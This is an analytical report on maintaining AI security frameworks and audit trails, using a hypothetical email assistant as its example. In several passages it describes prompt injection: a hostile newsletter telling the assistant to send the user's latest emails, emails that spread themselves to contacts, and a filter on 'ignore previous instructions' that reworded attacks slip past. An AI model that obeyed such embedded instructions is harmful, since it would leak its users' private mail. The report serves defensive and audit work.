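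NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes the limits of known mitigations. Its co-author Apostol Vassilev told SC Media that the new edition covers the theoretical barriers to robust AI so that organisations know about them and look for other ways to harden their infrastructure. The taxonomy also notes a lack of reliable benchmarks for measuring how well mitigations work. It recommends that researchers try to break the mitigations they propose, since a mitigation's value depends partly on attacks that nobody has yet devised. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and found that most gave far less protection than their designers had reported.

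A defence that fails a harder test may have been this weak all along, with nobody having tried hard enough to break it. But a framework entry that recommended one of these defences by name would still have looked sound on publication and poor after the retest, even though the threat it was meant to address hadn't changed.

OpenAI's retraining of the model in its Atlas browser is a clearer example of advice going out of date. Detailed advice about the old model's weaknesses became less useful, but the broader advice to expect some prompt injections to succeed and to limit what the browser can do didn't need to change.

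NIST revised both the threats and the mitigations in its taxonomy little more than a year after the 2024 edition. According to SC Media, the 2025 edition lists more indirect prompt injection techniques, including an email that makes the model send further malicious emails to everyone in the user's contacts. NIST renamed a class of attacks from "abuse" to "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits. It also divided the mitigations for direct injection by stage, from a model's initial training through later training and evaluation to deployment.

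### Level of detail

An entry's level of detail better explains these histories. Broad entries last longer than specific ones, whether they describe threats or controls. Four examples based on the email assistant show this pattern.

| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | "Prompt injection". Lasts for years, though editors may reclassify it. | The exact hidden text in one newsletter. Lasts until a filter recognises it or a new model ignores it. |
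| **Control** | "Restrict permissions". Has lasted for decades. | The rules of one filter, or a setting in one email product. Lasts until attackers reword their text or the supplier changes the product. |

The attack procedures that Cisco leaves out because they change too quickly belong in the upper right cell. Cisco is applying the premise about controls to threats, where it is just as reasonable. If Cisco published the exact text of every known injection, its catalogue would contain no controls but would still be out of date within weeks.

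Some controls are older than the threats they now address. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. It requires that every program and user have only the permissions needed for the job. The advice to give an email assistant as few permissions as possible applies the same principle to a language model, although prompt injection was not named as a threat until 2022.

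Some of the specific labels that ATT&CK applied to threats lasted only five years. In October 2019, MITRE added two Microsoft products, Azure Active Directory and Office 365, to the platforms that its techniques could apply to. MITRE's *Updates* (2024) for October reports that these labels, along with Google Workspace, were replaced by the general labels Identity Provider and Office Suite.

In the industrial part of ATT&CK, the number of broad mitigations rose from 52 to 53 between April and October 2026, while the number of more specific detection analytics rose from 96 to 302. The larger increase is partly an effect of editing, because MITRE added details about platforms and equipment to its detection advice. Even so, detailed controls need more work, because one broad piece of advice can cover many machines, whereas detection rules have to account for the differences between them.

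Mappings from a threat framework to commercial products go out of date when either the framework or the products change. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) plans to use AI to keep its mappings current with new versions of ATT&CK and with vendors' changing capabilities.

Broad categories change too, which is some evidence against the explanation. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion, one of the attacker goals at the top level of ATT&CK, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Cisco's merger was also at the highest level. On the control side, Popchanovska and colleagues extended an MIT taxonomy that had sorted 831 mitigations into 23 subcategories. They drew on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, 6,893 of which described some response, and added nine subcategories, a 39% increase in a list of very general controls.

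Much of this increase comes from a change of source. MIT had built its taxonomy from 13 published frameworks, which mostly recommend measures for an organisation to take in advance. The news articles describe what people did after something went wrong, so the new categories include legal enforcement, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial". Courts and fines are much older than AI, and denying that an incident happened is not a control in any useful sense. The study shows that the published frameworks had missed a good deal, but it doesn't show that broad controls are changing quickly.

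The same is true of the other broad changes. When editors revise a broad entry, they usually redraw a category's boundary, and the old text remains mostly true. Specific entries tend to become false because an attacker has reworded something or a supplier has updated a product. An entry's level of detail is a good predictor of whether it will become false, but is less useful for predicting when a committee will reorganise its categories.

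Equally specific controls can also age at different rates. A filter for hostile emails has to recognise hostile text, and attackers can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. If the company instead removes the assistant's sending function, attackers have nothing to rewrite, and the control works for as long as the function stays off. Controls that depend on recognising an attack probably age fastest because someone is actively trying to defeat them.

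### What is left of the argument

The version histories don't support the claim that controls as a class change faster than threats. In ATT&CK, the broad controls have been more stable than the threats, and in ATLAS, the lists of controls and threats have grown at about the same rate. OWASP kept its main advice on prompt injection in a revision that replaced two of its ten threats.

A narrower argument about detail still holds. Text that will soon be wrong shouldn't share an entry with text that will last, whether it covers attack strings or filter settings. A threat entry for prompt injection can safely include a requirement for approval before the company's assistant writes to a new address. It shouldn't include the menu location of that setting, or quote the hostile newsletter that works best this month, unless someone has agreed to check those details regularly.

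Claims about a control's effectiveness need separate treatment because they can go out of date even when the control is broad and old. "Filter the model's input" is likely to be reasonable advice for years, but the first proper test could disprove the claim that filtering stops most injections. A framework that makes such claims should at least include their date and the test behind them. Leaving out the control altogether would also remove advice that is still useful.

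The premise about mixing threats and controls is sound for a report that its publisher issues as a single document and leaves unchanged for a year. It is weaker for a website, where editors can correct one paragraph at any time. How much separating them helps there depends on how much work it takes to make a correction everywhere it is needed.

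## What each arrangement costs to maintain

Suppose a framework recommends a filter for hostile text as a defense against prompt injection, and a test then shows that the filter misses most attacks once attackers reword them. The framework now contains bad advice, and how much work it takes to correct depends on how many places the advice appears in and who is responsible for them.

### One failed filter

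In a bundled framework, the filter probably appears in several entries, because filtering is a standard response to prompt injection, jailbreaking and leaks of private data. If it appears in eight, an editor has to hear about the test, then find and rewrite all eight passages. A text search may miss some of them, because authors adapt their wording to the threat. One entry may call it "input filtering" and another "screening of untrusted content". If the editor corrects only five passages, readers will find warnings about the filter in some entries and recommendations to use it in others.

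With linked lists, the editor rewrites one control record, and every threat page that displays the record shows the new text. Someone still has to decide which of the eight references to keep, because the filter may be poor at catching reworded injections but good at spotting credit card numbers in a model's output. In ATLAS, the short notes on how a control helps against each technique need the same review. Editors can easily skip this review because every link still works. If nobody acts on the test, only one record is wrong, but readers reach it from eight threats.

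A threats-only framework doesn't list the filter, so its publisher has nothing to correct. The company with the email assistant chose the filter itself, so it and every other company that made the same choice have to find out about the test on their own. Any that don't will keep the error in their private threat models, where the framework's editors can't see it. The catalogue could be up to date while most of its users relied on a filter that doesn't work.

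### The cost of a year's changes

A small model helps to compare the costs. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A framework has 40 threats with five controls each, which makes 200 pairings of a threat with a control. The editors draw on a stock of 25 controls, so each control appears in an average of

d = 200 / 25 = 8 entries.

In the model, 20% of the threats and 50% of the controls change each year, which is 8 threats and 12.5 controls. The model uses these rates because the usual argument for separating threats from controls depends on controls changing that much faster. The frameworks' histories don't show such a large difference.

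There are two kinds of work. An edit rewrites one passage. A check decides whether a control still fits a threat, without rewriting anything.

| Work in a year | Bundled | Linked lists | Threats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to threats | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Edits to controls | 12.5 × 8 = 100 | 12.5 | Left to users |
| Checks after a threat changes | 8 × 5 = 40 | 8 × 5 = 40 | Left to users |
| Checks after a control changes | Part of the edit | 12.5 × 8 = 100 | Left to users |
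| **Publisher's total** | 108 edits, 40 checks | 20.5 edits, 140 checks | 8 edits |

In the bundled framework, an editor who rewrites the filter advice in the jailbreaking entry is already thinking about jailbreaking, so the change needs no separate check. With linked lists, the editor rewrites the advice once, without a particular threat in mind, and then has to check the eight references to it.

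Let *c* be the cost of a check as a share of the cost of an edit. Linking is cheaper than bundling when

20.5 + 140c < 108 + 40c,

which means when c is below 0.875. If a check costs a quarter as much as an edit, bundling costs the equivalent of 118 edits a year and linking 55.5, a saving of 62.5.

The general formula shows what drives this result. If *m* controls change in a year, linking saves

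m(d − 1) − mdc = md(1 − 1/d − c).

The first term on the left is the number of edits that linking avoids, since each changed control needs one edit instead of d. The second is the work added by the extra checks. Changes to threats don't appear because they cause the same work in both arrangements. Linking therefore takes less work when c is below 1 − 1/d, which is 0.875 when d is 8.

The saving from linking is proportional to how fast controls change. If 10% of the controls changed in a year instead of 50%, linking would save 12.5 edits instead of 62.5. If checks took so much work that linking added work overall, faster change would add even more. Whether separation saves work depends on how much work a check takes and how often controls can be reused. When each control belongs to a single threat, d is 1 and linking saves nothing, however fast the controls change. An editor considering splitting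 a catalogue should therefore count how often its controls recur before asking how quickly they go out of date.

Judgement's share of the work in an edit, c, can exceed the limit of 0.875 because some checks take a lot of work. An editor can read in a minute that a filter looks for hostile text and that jailbreaks contain it, but finding out whether the filter stops jailbreaks takes a round of simulated attacks. Rewriting a paragraph is trivial by comparison. Editors of a bundled framework need the same test results before they can rewrite their entries, so almost all of the work in an edit is then judgement, and c is close to 1. Linked lists save a lot of writing, but editors still have to make nearly all of the same judgements.

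In some real catalogues, controls are reused much less than in the model. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Mitigation Catalog* accompanies MAESTRO, a method that divides a system of AI agents into seven layers. Of its 118 controls, nine apply to every threat or to every cross-layer threat, and the other 109 list an average of 1.9 threats each. With d at 1.9, linking saves work only if a check takes less than about 0.47 times as much work as an edit. If a check takes a quarter as much work, linking saves about 0.4 edits per changed control, compared with 5 in the model.

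Part of the reason is the level of detail in the MAESTRO catalogue, which has separate controls for rolling back a model, a knowledge base and an agent's workflow. One broad "rollback" control would have a higher d and take less work to maintain, but a team would learn less from it about what to restore.

The threats-only column has the lowest total because the publisher leaves the rest of the work to the companies using the framework. Suppose 100 companies use it and each relies on ten of the 25 controls. If half of the controls change in a year, the companies together have 500 changes to find and assess, whereas the publisher of linked lists would make 12.5 edits. Some of this work isn't duplicated, because each company has to decide whether a changed control suits its own system. But all 100 companies would have to repeat the same work to discover that the filter has failed, and some won't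 do it.

### How mappings go out of date

The usefulness of linked lists depends on the quality of the references between them. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has one of the largest programmes for making such references, which maps other organisations' controls to ATT&CK. Under CTID's *Methodology Overview*, an analyst takes a control and identifies the attacker goals it bears on, then the techniques and sub-techniques. For the cloud mappings, the analyst also scores how well the control protects against, detects or responds to each technique as Minimal, Partial or Significant, taking into account how often the control runs and how accurate it is.

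The number of links grows quickly when each threat can map to many controls and each control to many threats. Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* reports more than 6,300 links between ATT&CK and SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2026) describes a newer mapping from the Cloud Security Alliance's controls, which has more than 900 links. CTID's research director, Jon Baker, told Infosec Institute that mappings are "often error prone and difficult to maintain".

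CTID's mapping for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, shows how a mapping goes out of date when nobody maintains it. Bergeron (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, reports that it stayed on version 9 of ATT&CK for more than three years, during which MITRE added 107 techniques and modified 480. The old links may well have been correct for version 9, but the mapping didn't cover the new techniques. A user who found no AWS control for a technique couldn't tell whether the analysts had looked and found none or had finished before the technique was added. Other mappings were also out of date at the end of 2024, including the one for Microsoft's Azure, which was still on version 8.2.

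Bergeron calls occasional updates "costly", and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) responded with a regular programme to release an updated mapping every six weeks. Seven organisations back the programme, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. CTID completed the AWS update in under six weeks. The ATT&CK Sync tool lists everything that has changed between two versions, and CTID's *ATT&CK Control Framework Mappings* reports that it cut labour hours for one update of the NIST mapping by 75%. The tool can find the links that need checking, but people still have to judge them.

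Tools built on ATT&CK have the same problem as mappings. They are usually tied to the version that was current when their developers made them, according to *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025). When MITRE gave new identifiers to the techniques in two parts of ATT&CK in October 2018, users had to update their saved files for the ATT&CK Navigator, a tool for marking techniques on a chart. MITRE can also restore withdrawn entries. In October 2026 it restored a mobile technique that it had last listed in version 11, so a team that had deleted its references to the technique may now want them back.

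A broken reference is easy to notice, but Cisco's reuse of OB-002 is more troublesome because the old reference still leads to a valid entry. MITRE was more helpful when it split the Defense Evasion goal in April 2026. It published guidance on moving to the two replacements, though users still had to apply that guidance to their own documents.

When different groups maintain the threat and control lists, it is less clear who should repair the links between them. Infosecurity Magazine describes D3FEND as MITRE's complement to ATT&CK, and AIDEFEND as a framework in which security researchers have pooled mitigations for threats from catalogues such as ATLAS. MITRE owns both D3FEND and ATT&CK, so it can coordinate their releases. AIDEFEND's maintainers have to keep up with catalogues that other people edit, and might have to repair references if MITRE merged two ATLAS techniques, even if the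 merger was correct.

### What a link leaves out

Even an up-to-date mapping can mislead, because its links usually record that a control helps but not how much. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors* lists this among the industry's problems and finds no systematic way to express how much risk one of the Alliance's controls removes for a given ATT&CK threat. A mapping would link prompt injection once to the company's approval step from the earlier example and once to a poster reminding employees to be careful. The approval step reduced the expected number of successful leaks from four a year to one every five years, while the poster might prevent one leak in a decade.

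CTID's three scores are an improvement, but it gives them only in its cloud mappings, and they can go out of date like any other claim about effectiveness. An attacker's new method can reduce a control's protection from Significant to Minimal even if neither the control nor the technique's description changes.

Because links are unweighted, a mapping depends heavily on how strong a connection must be before an analyst records it. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Controls Mapping to NCSC Cyber Essentials v3.2* (2026) states a preference for too few links over too many. Another organisation might include every control that could conceivably help. Its mapping would look more complete, but a user couldn't tell whether the extra links meant better protection or a lower standard for inclusion.

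Readers of the MAESTRO catalogue can easily mistake coverage for protection, because its "Addresses" column links controls to threats without indicating how fully each control addresses them. For example, the column links a control that analyses traffic between agents to emergent collusion, in which agents begin to work together in ways nobody planned. But the notes at the end list emergent collusion among the threats that the catalogue does not directly address, because the traffic analysis "provides detection only". A program that counted links would mark the threat as covered, and people would have to read the notes to learn that nothing in the catalogue prevents it.

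Agentic Threat Modeling deserves credit for publishing those notes. They describe several other threats as "partially addressed" and defer dedicated controls for twelve emerging attack patterns to the next version. Many mappings have no such notes, so empty cells are the only sign of a gap.

The same problem affects ATT&CK, although it has far more people working on it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense summarises a case study of 144 Windows detection rules, which found that mappings alone don't show the depth or quality of detection. Another of its studies, based on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how well the rules work. This matters most when someone offers a mapping as evidence that a system is secure.

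### ATT&CK's shared mitigations

MITRE ATT&CK's *Mitigation Schema*, a guide for developers whose software reads the data, explains that before the July 2019 redesign, each mitigation was tied to one technique and shared its identifier. In the model's terms, d was 1. But advice such as multi-factor authentication recurred in many entries, and MITRE had no record of where it had reused each control.

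MITRE said the redesign would make information about mitigations easier to find and match how ATT&CK for mobile devices already worked. Previously, a reader who wanted to know which techniques multi-factor authentication could mitigate had to search the text of one technique after another. Now each shared mitigation has a page that lists its techniques, and each technique's page has a table that explains how its mitigations apply. MITRE's announcement does not mention controls going out of date.

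The redesign had drawbacks for users. MITRE removed the old text from the website and kept it only in the data files, as withdrawn entries. A copy in a collection from MISP, an open project for sharing threat information, shows the style. For an attack that hijacks Windows software components, it warns that blocking changes to these components could disrupt legitimate programs, and suggests whitelisting with tools such as Microsoft's AppLocker. A broad category like Execution Prevention can't contain this kind of detail, so someone must still write and maintain it in the note for each technique.

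In ATT&CK, a withdrawn mitigation has the same identifier as its technique, so a program that reads all of the data can confuse the two. MITRE still warns developers about these collisions and says they can filter out the old entries.

This was fairly little work for such a large change, mainly because MITRE left the techniques alone. A company's threat model could keep citing the same attacks and needed new references only for its controls. Introducing sub-techniques a year later disrupted existing mappings more, because it changed the techniques they all referred to.

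### Germany's IT-Grundschutz

The German redesign made more work for users. IT-Grundschutz, roughly "baseline IT protection", is a security framework that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published since 1994. *IT-Grundschutz heute und morgen*, a 2017 slide deck by Essoh, shows that in the classic version, a module on a subject such as file servers referred to entries in separate catalogues of threats and safeguards, the BSI's word for controls. The BSI had therefore already linked its lists of threats and controls, but they still became unwieldy.

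The BSI dealt with the threats first. *Elementare Gefährdungen* (Münch, c. 2011) explains that some threats in the five catalogues were so general that almost every module cited them, while others mattered to one aspect of a single module. Working through them all made risk analysis slow, so the BSI condensed them into 46 "elementary threats", such as fire, eavesdropping and identity theft, which didn't depend on particular products. It stopped at 46 because a shorter list would have been too abstract to use in a risk assessment.

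Many of the old threats described missing controls. One was inadequate emergency planning for a Samba server, a kind of file server. Münch points out that poor planning doesn't itself endanger information, and identifies the failure of the file service as the actual threat. If a catalogue defines a threat as the absence of a particular safeguard, its editors have to revise the threat whenever they replace the safeguard, even if threats and safeguards are in separate lists. An AI catalogue would have the same problem with an entry called "missing prompt filter".

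In 2017 the BSI replaced the catalogues with a Compendium, whose modules are about ten pages long and contain requirements instead of safeguards. A requirement states what an organisation must achieve, and the organisation chooses how. Essoh gives several reasons for the change, including that IT was changing quickly, the catalogues had grown greatly, and users' resources had not kept up. The BSI also wanted to publish new advice faster.

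The BSI moved the detailed safeguards to separate implementation notes. Its *Umsetzungshinweise zum IT-Grundschutz-Kompendium* explains that these notes are not part of the Compendium and that the BSI revises them continually. Each module still describes the threats to its subject alongside the requirements. The evidence on level of detail supports this division, which keeps threats and broad controls together and puts specific controls elsewhere.

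BSI's *Instructions on security concept migration* (2018) told organisations using the old version to select their modules again from scratch and recheck every requirement. They also had to base their risk analyses on the elementary threats, since the old specific threats no longer counted. BSI stopped taking certification requests under the old standard at the end of September 2018, although organisations could use the old catalogues until September 2021.

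To help with the move, the BSI published tables that map the old safeguards to the new requirements. A cross marks related content, and a grade from 1 to 3 shows how much of the requirement the old safeguards cover:

- **1:** safeguards from the corresponding old module cover it fully
- **2:** they cover it fully only with the help of safeguards from other modules
- **3:** they may leave part of it uncovered

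Users learn much more from these grades than from a bare link. For example, the old safeguard on security policies for client computers covered nearly all of the new requirement, but the BSI had added a duty to check regularly that the policy was in force and document the results, so the pair got a 3. An organisation that looked only at the cross could have copied its old answer and missed the new duty. Even with grades, the BSI warns that the tables don't always match one to one and may contain errors, and asks users to report any they find.

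The upkeep model counts only the publisher's work, so it leaves out the work users do to migrate. Suppose the publisher saves 62.5 edits a year by moving to linked lists, and each of 200 users spends the equivalent of five edits on the migration. The users' 1,000 edits equal 16 years of the publisher's savings. A redesign may still be worthwhile, since users may gain from a shorter and clearer framework. But the migration work is a reason to choose an arrangement early, while few people depend on the existing one.

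The BSI is now revising its framework again. heise online's *Excel spreadsheet instead of Word lists* reported in 2024 that the BSI considered parts of the documentation convoluted and redundant, and planned a machine-readable version called IT-Grundschutz++. The BSI released the new catalogue on 1 January 2026. According to Puppe, in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*, the accompanying guide is only for pilot projects, and existing users still need a migration path and tools. The 2023 edition remains valid until the end of 2028. Its tables linking threats to requirements probably won't work with the new version, so someone will have to redo the mapping.

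## What an auditor can check

An auditor checks whether a system meets a requirement and reports the result. The auditor needs a requirement that a company can either meet or fail, evidence of whether the company met it, a date or version for both the requirement and the evidence, and a reason the requirement applies to the system. Neither a threat description nor advice about controls provides all four.

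An auditor can't pass or fail a company on the statement "Prompt injection is possible", because it is true of every assistant that reads email from strangers. The auditor can check only whether the company considered the threat. Some requirements cover just this step. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *AI Threat Modeling & Risk Assessment* (2026), one of 1,534 controls in a general catalogue, requires threat modelling of an AI system's attack surfaces, adversarial threats and abuse scenarios, but names no individual threats. A threats-only framework gives the auditor a list to check for threats the company missed.

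*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) presents 53 threats in nine domains as a definitive "Audit Checklist" for completeness. A company could discuss and tick off all 53 without changing its system. Huwyler also fit all 133 real incidents he examined into the taxonomy. But 81 of them went under Misuse, a domain that includes both prompt injection and deepfakes, so the fit is weak evidence that the list of individual threats is complete.

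"Filter inputs" has the opposite problem, because a company can meet it while the threat remains. Suppose the company's filter blocks any email containing the words "ignore previous instructions". The auditor sees that the filter is on, reads its settings, finds a log of blocked messages and passes the company. The hostile newsletter still gets through, because its instruction to send the ten latest emails is worded differently.

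An auditor can also look up the wrong threat when a reference omits the list's edition. A RAND table links security controls to OWASP's numbered threats and uses LLM06 for sensitive information disclosure. That was its number in OWASP's first edition, but in the 2025 edition LLM06 is excessive agency. RAND gives the year for threats from OWASP's list for programming interfaces, such as API4:2023, but not for those from the language model list. A careful reader would notice the mismatch from the titles beside the numbers, but a program that matched only identifiers would not.

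### From the threat to the accepted risk

A full trace from threat to residual risk for the email assistant has seven steps. The dates and test results are invented, and the costs come from the earlier example.

| Step | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider extracts private mail by hiding instructions in a message |
| Why it applies | Strangers can write to the mailbox, and the assistant can read and send mail |
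| Control objective | The assistant sends mail only to people the employee has chosen to send it to |
| Specific control | From 1 March, a window shows the recipient and full text of any message to a new address, and the employee must approve it |
| Test | The team plants 3,000 hostile emails in the mailboxes of employees who don't know when the test will happen |
| Evidence | The test report of 20 March (no leaks), the exported settings and the log of approvals |
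| Residual risk | No more than about 1,000 euros a year, which the head of operations accepts on 25 March |

The control objective describes what has to be true for the threat to be under control, without prescribing how to achieve it. It is easy to leave out, but without it the auditor can check only whether the approval window exists, not whether it controls the threat.

The test's size matters because the residual risk depends on it. If a test of *n* attacks produces no successes, a common rule of thumb puts the true success rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 emails that is one in a thousand. With the earlier figures of 200 hostile emails a year and 5,000 euros per leak, the upper limit on the company's expected loss is

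200 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 1,000 euros a year.

A clean test with only 300 emails would support a limit of 10,000 euros, half of what the company expected to lose with no control. An auditor can check this arithmetic without being an expert on language models. It's harder to judge whether the planted emails resemble what attackers will send, and the rule of thumb holds only if they do.

The auditor also samples 40 entries from the approval log and finds that in three of them the employee approved the message within a second. The window works as designed, but some employees aren't reading what it shows. The auditor therefore passes the control in the March audit report and records the weakness.

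### After the company replaces the control

In September the company drops the approval window because employees find it tiresome. The assistant can now write only to addresses the employee has already written to by hand. The threat and the objective are the same, but the new control meets the objective less well, because an employee who once answered a stranger's question has put that stranger on the list of permitted addresses. The March test didn't cover the new control, so the company needs a new test and a new decision about the residual risk.

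If a company discovers in December that it had a leak in April, an auditor may want to know what the March audit established. The answer depends on how the company kept its records.

If the company lists each threat and its controls in one entry, the March report cites only that entry. If someone rewrote the entry in September, replacing the approval window with the address rule, the auditor can no longer tell from it which control passed in March. If the company kept a dated edition from March, the auditor can find the threat, the control and the explanation together there.

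With linked lists, the March report cites one threat record and one control record. If the company retired the old control record and created a new one, the auditor can still read the old one. But if somebody typed the new address rule into the old record, the March report now appears to show that this rule passed a test that was never run on it. This is worse than a missing record because the auditor has no reason to suspect an error.

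| How the company kept its records | Control that passed in March | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled, entry overwritten | Lost | Lost |
| Bundled, dated editions kept | Recoverable | Recoverable, if the entry explained it |
| Linked, control record overwritten | Lost, and the record misleads | Unreliable, because any note now sits beside the wrong control |
| Linked, old records kept but old links deleted | Recoverable | Lost, if the link held the explanation |
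| Linked, old records and dated links kept | Recoverable | Recoverable, if the link explained it |

The test report, the approval log and the signed acceptance of the risk survive whatever happens to the threat model, provided the company filed them separately. An auditor who has those records and a copy of the old settings can reconstruct most of the March audit.

Keeping old versions therefore matters more for checking past findings than separating threats from controls does. Bundling has a small advantage here, since one edition number identifies the threat, the control and the connection between them, whereas linked lists need a version number for each. Linked lists help at the next audit, when the auditor can see that only the control has changed and reuse the March work on why the threat applies.

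### The Common Criteria

Since the 1990s, makers of IT products have had to write out this kind of reasoning to get a product certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. They list the threats to the product, any security policies it has to enforce and their assumptions about where people will use it. From these they derive security objectives for the product and for its surroundings. They then turn the product's objectives into detailed requirements, mostly taken from a standard catalogue.

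The maker has to trace the objectives to the threats they counter, leaving no threat or objective unmatched, and explain in writing why those objectives are enough. The maker does the same for the step from objectives to requirements, and the evaluator checks all of it. A table of crosses would supply only the tracing, without the explanation. More recent versions of the standard also allow the maker to go directly from threats to requirements, without separate objectives for the product.

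Separating the product from its surroundings would be useful for the email assistant. Showing the approval window is an objective for the product, while getting employees to read it is an objective for the surroundings. The three hasty approvals were failures to meet the second objective, and a supplier couldn't fix them just by proving that the window always appears.

Sound reasoning can still start from convenient assumptions. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 under a protection profile, a baseline set of requirements that governments or groups of users write for a class of products. This profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users, so the certificate could be correct and still be poor evidence of how the system would cope with attackers on the internet. Profiles stop each maker from choosing which threats its own product is evaluated against,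 but any weak assumptions in a profile apply to every product that follows it.

### SAFE-AI

US federal agencies generally choose their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST had not revised it for AI when the MITRE team wrote *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), so the team linked it to ATLAS, an existing catalogue of attacks, and identified 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI might affect.

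An assessor can read each row of the main table from left to right. The row begins with a threat and a paragraph on why it matters for AI, then lists SP 800-53 controls for four parts of the system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. It ends with the residual risk, which is what the controls won't solve, and a related ATLAS identifier.

Two rows are relevant to the email assistant. One is titled "Insecure deserialization" but covers command sequences that make a system carry out unauthorised tasks, with prompt attacks on language models as the most prominent recent example. For the platform, the model and the data, it lists the control SI-10, which requires an organisation to check the validity of inputs. According to the residual risk entry, attackers may exploit unknown flaws in a neural network's logic even through "carefully sanitized and validated" data.

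A company can therefore pass SI-10 and still suffer a successful prompt injection, and the assessor can see this from the table. SI-10 is also weak as an audit requirement because it lets the organisation specify which inputs to check. If the company specifies the employee's requests but not the text of incoming emails, it can fully meet the control without ever examining the newsletter.

The row on sensitive information disclosure fits the assistant better. Its concerns include prompts that make an AI component leak information from connected data sources, such as a mailbox. Its controls include AC-06, least privilege, for all four parts of the system. According to the residual risk entry, it can be hard to find every way information might leak, and continuous monitoring is needed.

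Residual risk varies a good deal from row to row. Kressel and colleagues expect little risk to remain from attacks on the power supply after proper planning, but they say none of the listed measures can rule out an attack through a previously unknown flaw. The entries describe residual risk in words rather than numbers, so an agency still has to estimate its own losses and decide what it can tolerate.

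The reasons for individual controls are less complete. The row on prompt attacks also lists SC-05, which protects against attacks that overload a system, but the row's explanation covers only malicious commands and the need to validate data. A Common Criteria evaluator would want to know what SC-05 contributes.

SAFE-AI also helps assessors gather evidence by giving them interview questions for the people responsible for each control, grouped by part of the system. The answers become part of the agency's usual assessment, in which staff fix the problems they can, assessors recheck those controls, and a plan of action covers the rest. If an agency buys its AI as a service, it has to establish which part of each control the supplier handles and which part it must handle itself. Otherwise, the agency and the supplier could each assume that the other was checking incoming text.

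### HITRUST's certificate

HITRUST, a US certification body for information security, maps AI threats to requirements that an outside assessor can check. Its AI security certification considers 13 threats, including prompt injection and excessive agency, and up to 44 requirements.

The number of requirements depends on the system. Every AI system has to meet 27. Predictive machine learning adds nine and generative AI adds another five, for a total of 41. Using confidential data adds three more, and having a confidential model adds two. Both of these last groups include encryption and data minimisation, which is presumably why the maximum is 44 and not 46. The email assistant retrieves private mail to answer questions, so it would probably have to meet all 44. The auditor can also see from these characteristics why each requirement applies.

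HITRUST requires a company to filter inputs, limit a generative model's permissions, allow people to intervene, and carry out security evaluations such as simulated attacks. It also requires threat modelling that assesses the system's exposure to the identified threats and finds existing countermeasures. Its headings for this group of requirements include "What are we doing about it?" and "Are the countermeasures working?", which are close to the third and fourth questions of threat modelling. The assessor can therefore ask for test results as well as proof that a filter exists.

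Only organisations that deploy AI systems can get the certificate. According to HITRUST, a software vendor that builds OpenAI's GPT-4o into its own product qualifies, but a job site whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot does not. If the company had bought the email assistant as a finished product, it would have to ask the supplier for a certificate. A deployer can rely on its AI supplier's assessment for part or all of 25 of the 44 requirements, if the supplier takes part in HITRUST's scheme.

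HITRUST names the versions of the documents behind its baseline, so an auditor can see how old the baseline is. Version 11.4.0 of its framework incorporates version 1.1.0 of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, along with ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange as they stood in the third quarter of 2024. OWASP has since revised the Top 10, and MITRE has added many attacks on agents to ATLAS. "Q3 2024" is imprecise for an online guide that can change at any time, so an auditor would need a saved copy to recover the exact text.

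A certificate lasts for one or two years, depending on the broader HITRUST assessment it accompanies. HITRUST warns that the requirements are not exhaustive and advises organisations to go beyond them where their circumstances require it. That is sensible advice, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the supplier followed it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes a different approach, naming classes of attack and leaving the technical measures open. Under Article 15(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these problems:

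- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The paragraph doesn't name prompt injection, although the hostile newsletter is arguably an input designed to make a model err. It also doesn't specify a filter, an approval step or an acceptable number of leaks. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that also screened job applications probably would be, and its auditor would have to decide what "appropriate" means for that system.

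The main candidate to fill this gap is prEN 18282, a draft European standard. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), by CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, presents it as support for Article 15(5). According to DIN, their German member, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. Auditors need such criteria because the Act provides none.

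The draft combines bundled and linked arrangements. It groups measures by class of attack and sorts them by the Act's five verbs, from preventing an attack to controlling its effects. It also has clauses on linking threats to vulnerabilities and measures, accepting risks, setting acceptance criteria for tests and documenting the results. A non-binding annex gives examples of particular threats and measures, so the committee could update them without changing what companies must do. The measures for the Act's five classes of attack take up about eleven pages, while threats specific to generative AI, including language models, get roughly one. Prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first, may therefore be covered in less detail than data poisoning.

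The May 2026 draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. Germany's public consultation, announced in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), closed on 15 July. A companion standard on risk management is further behind. Its German consultation runs until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

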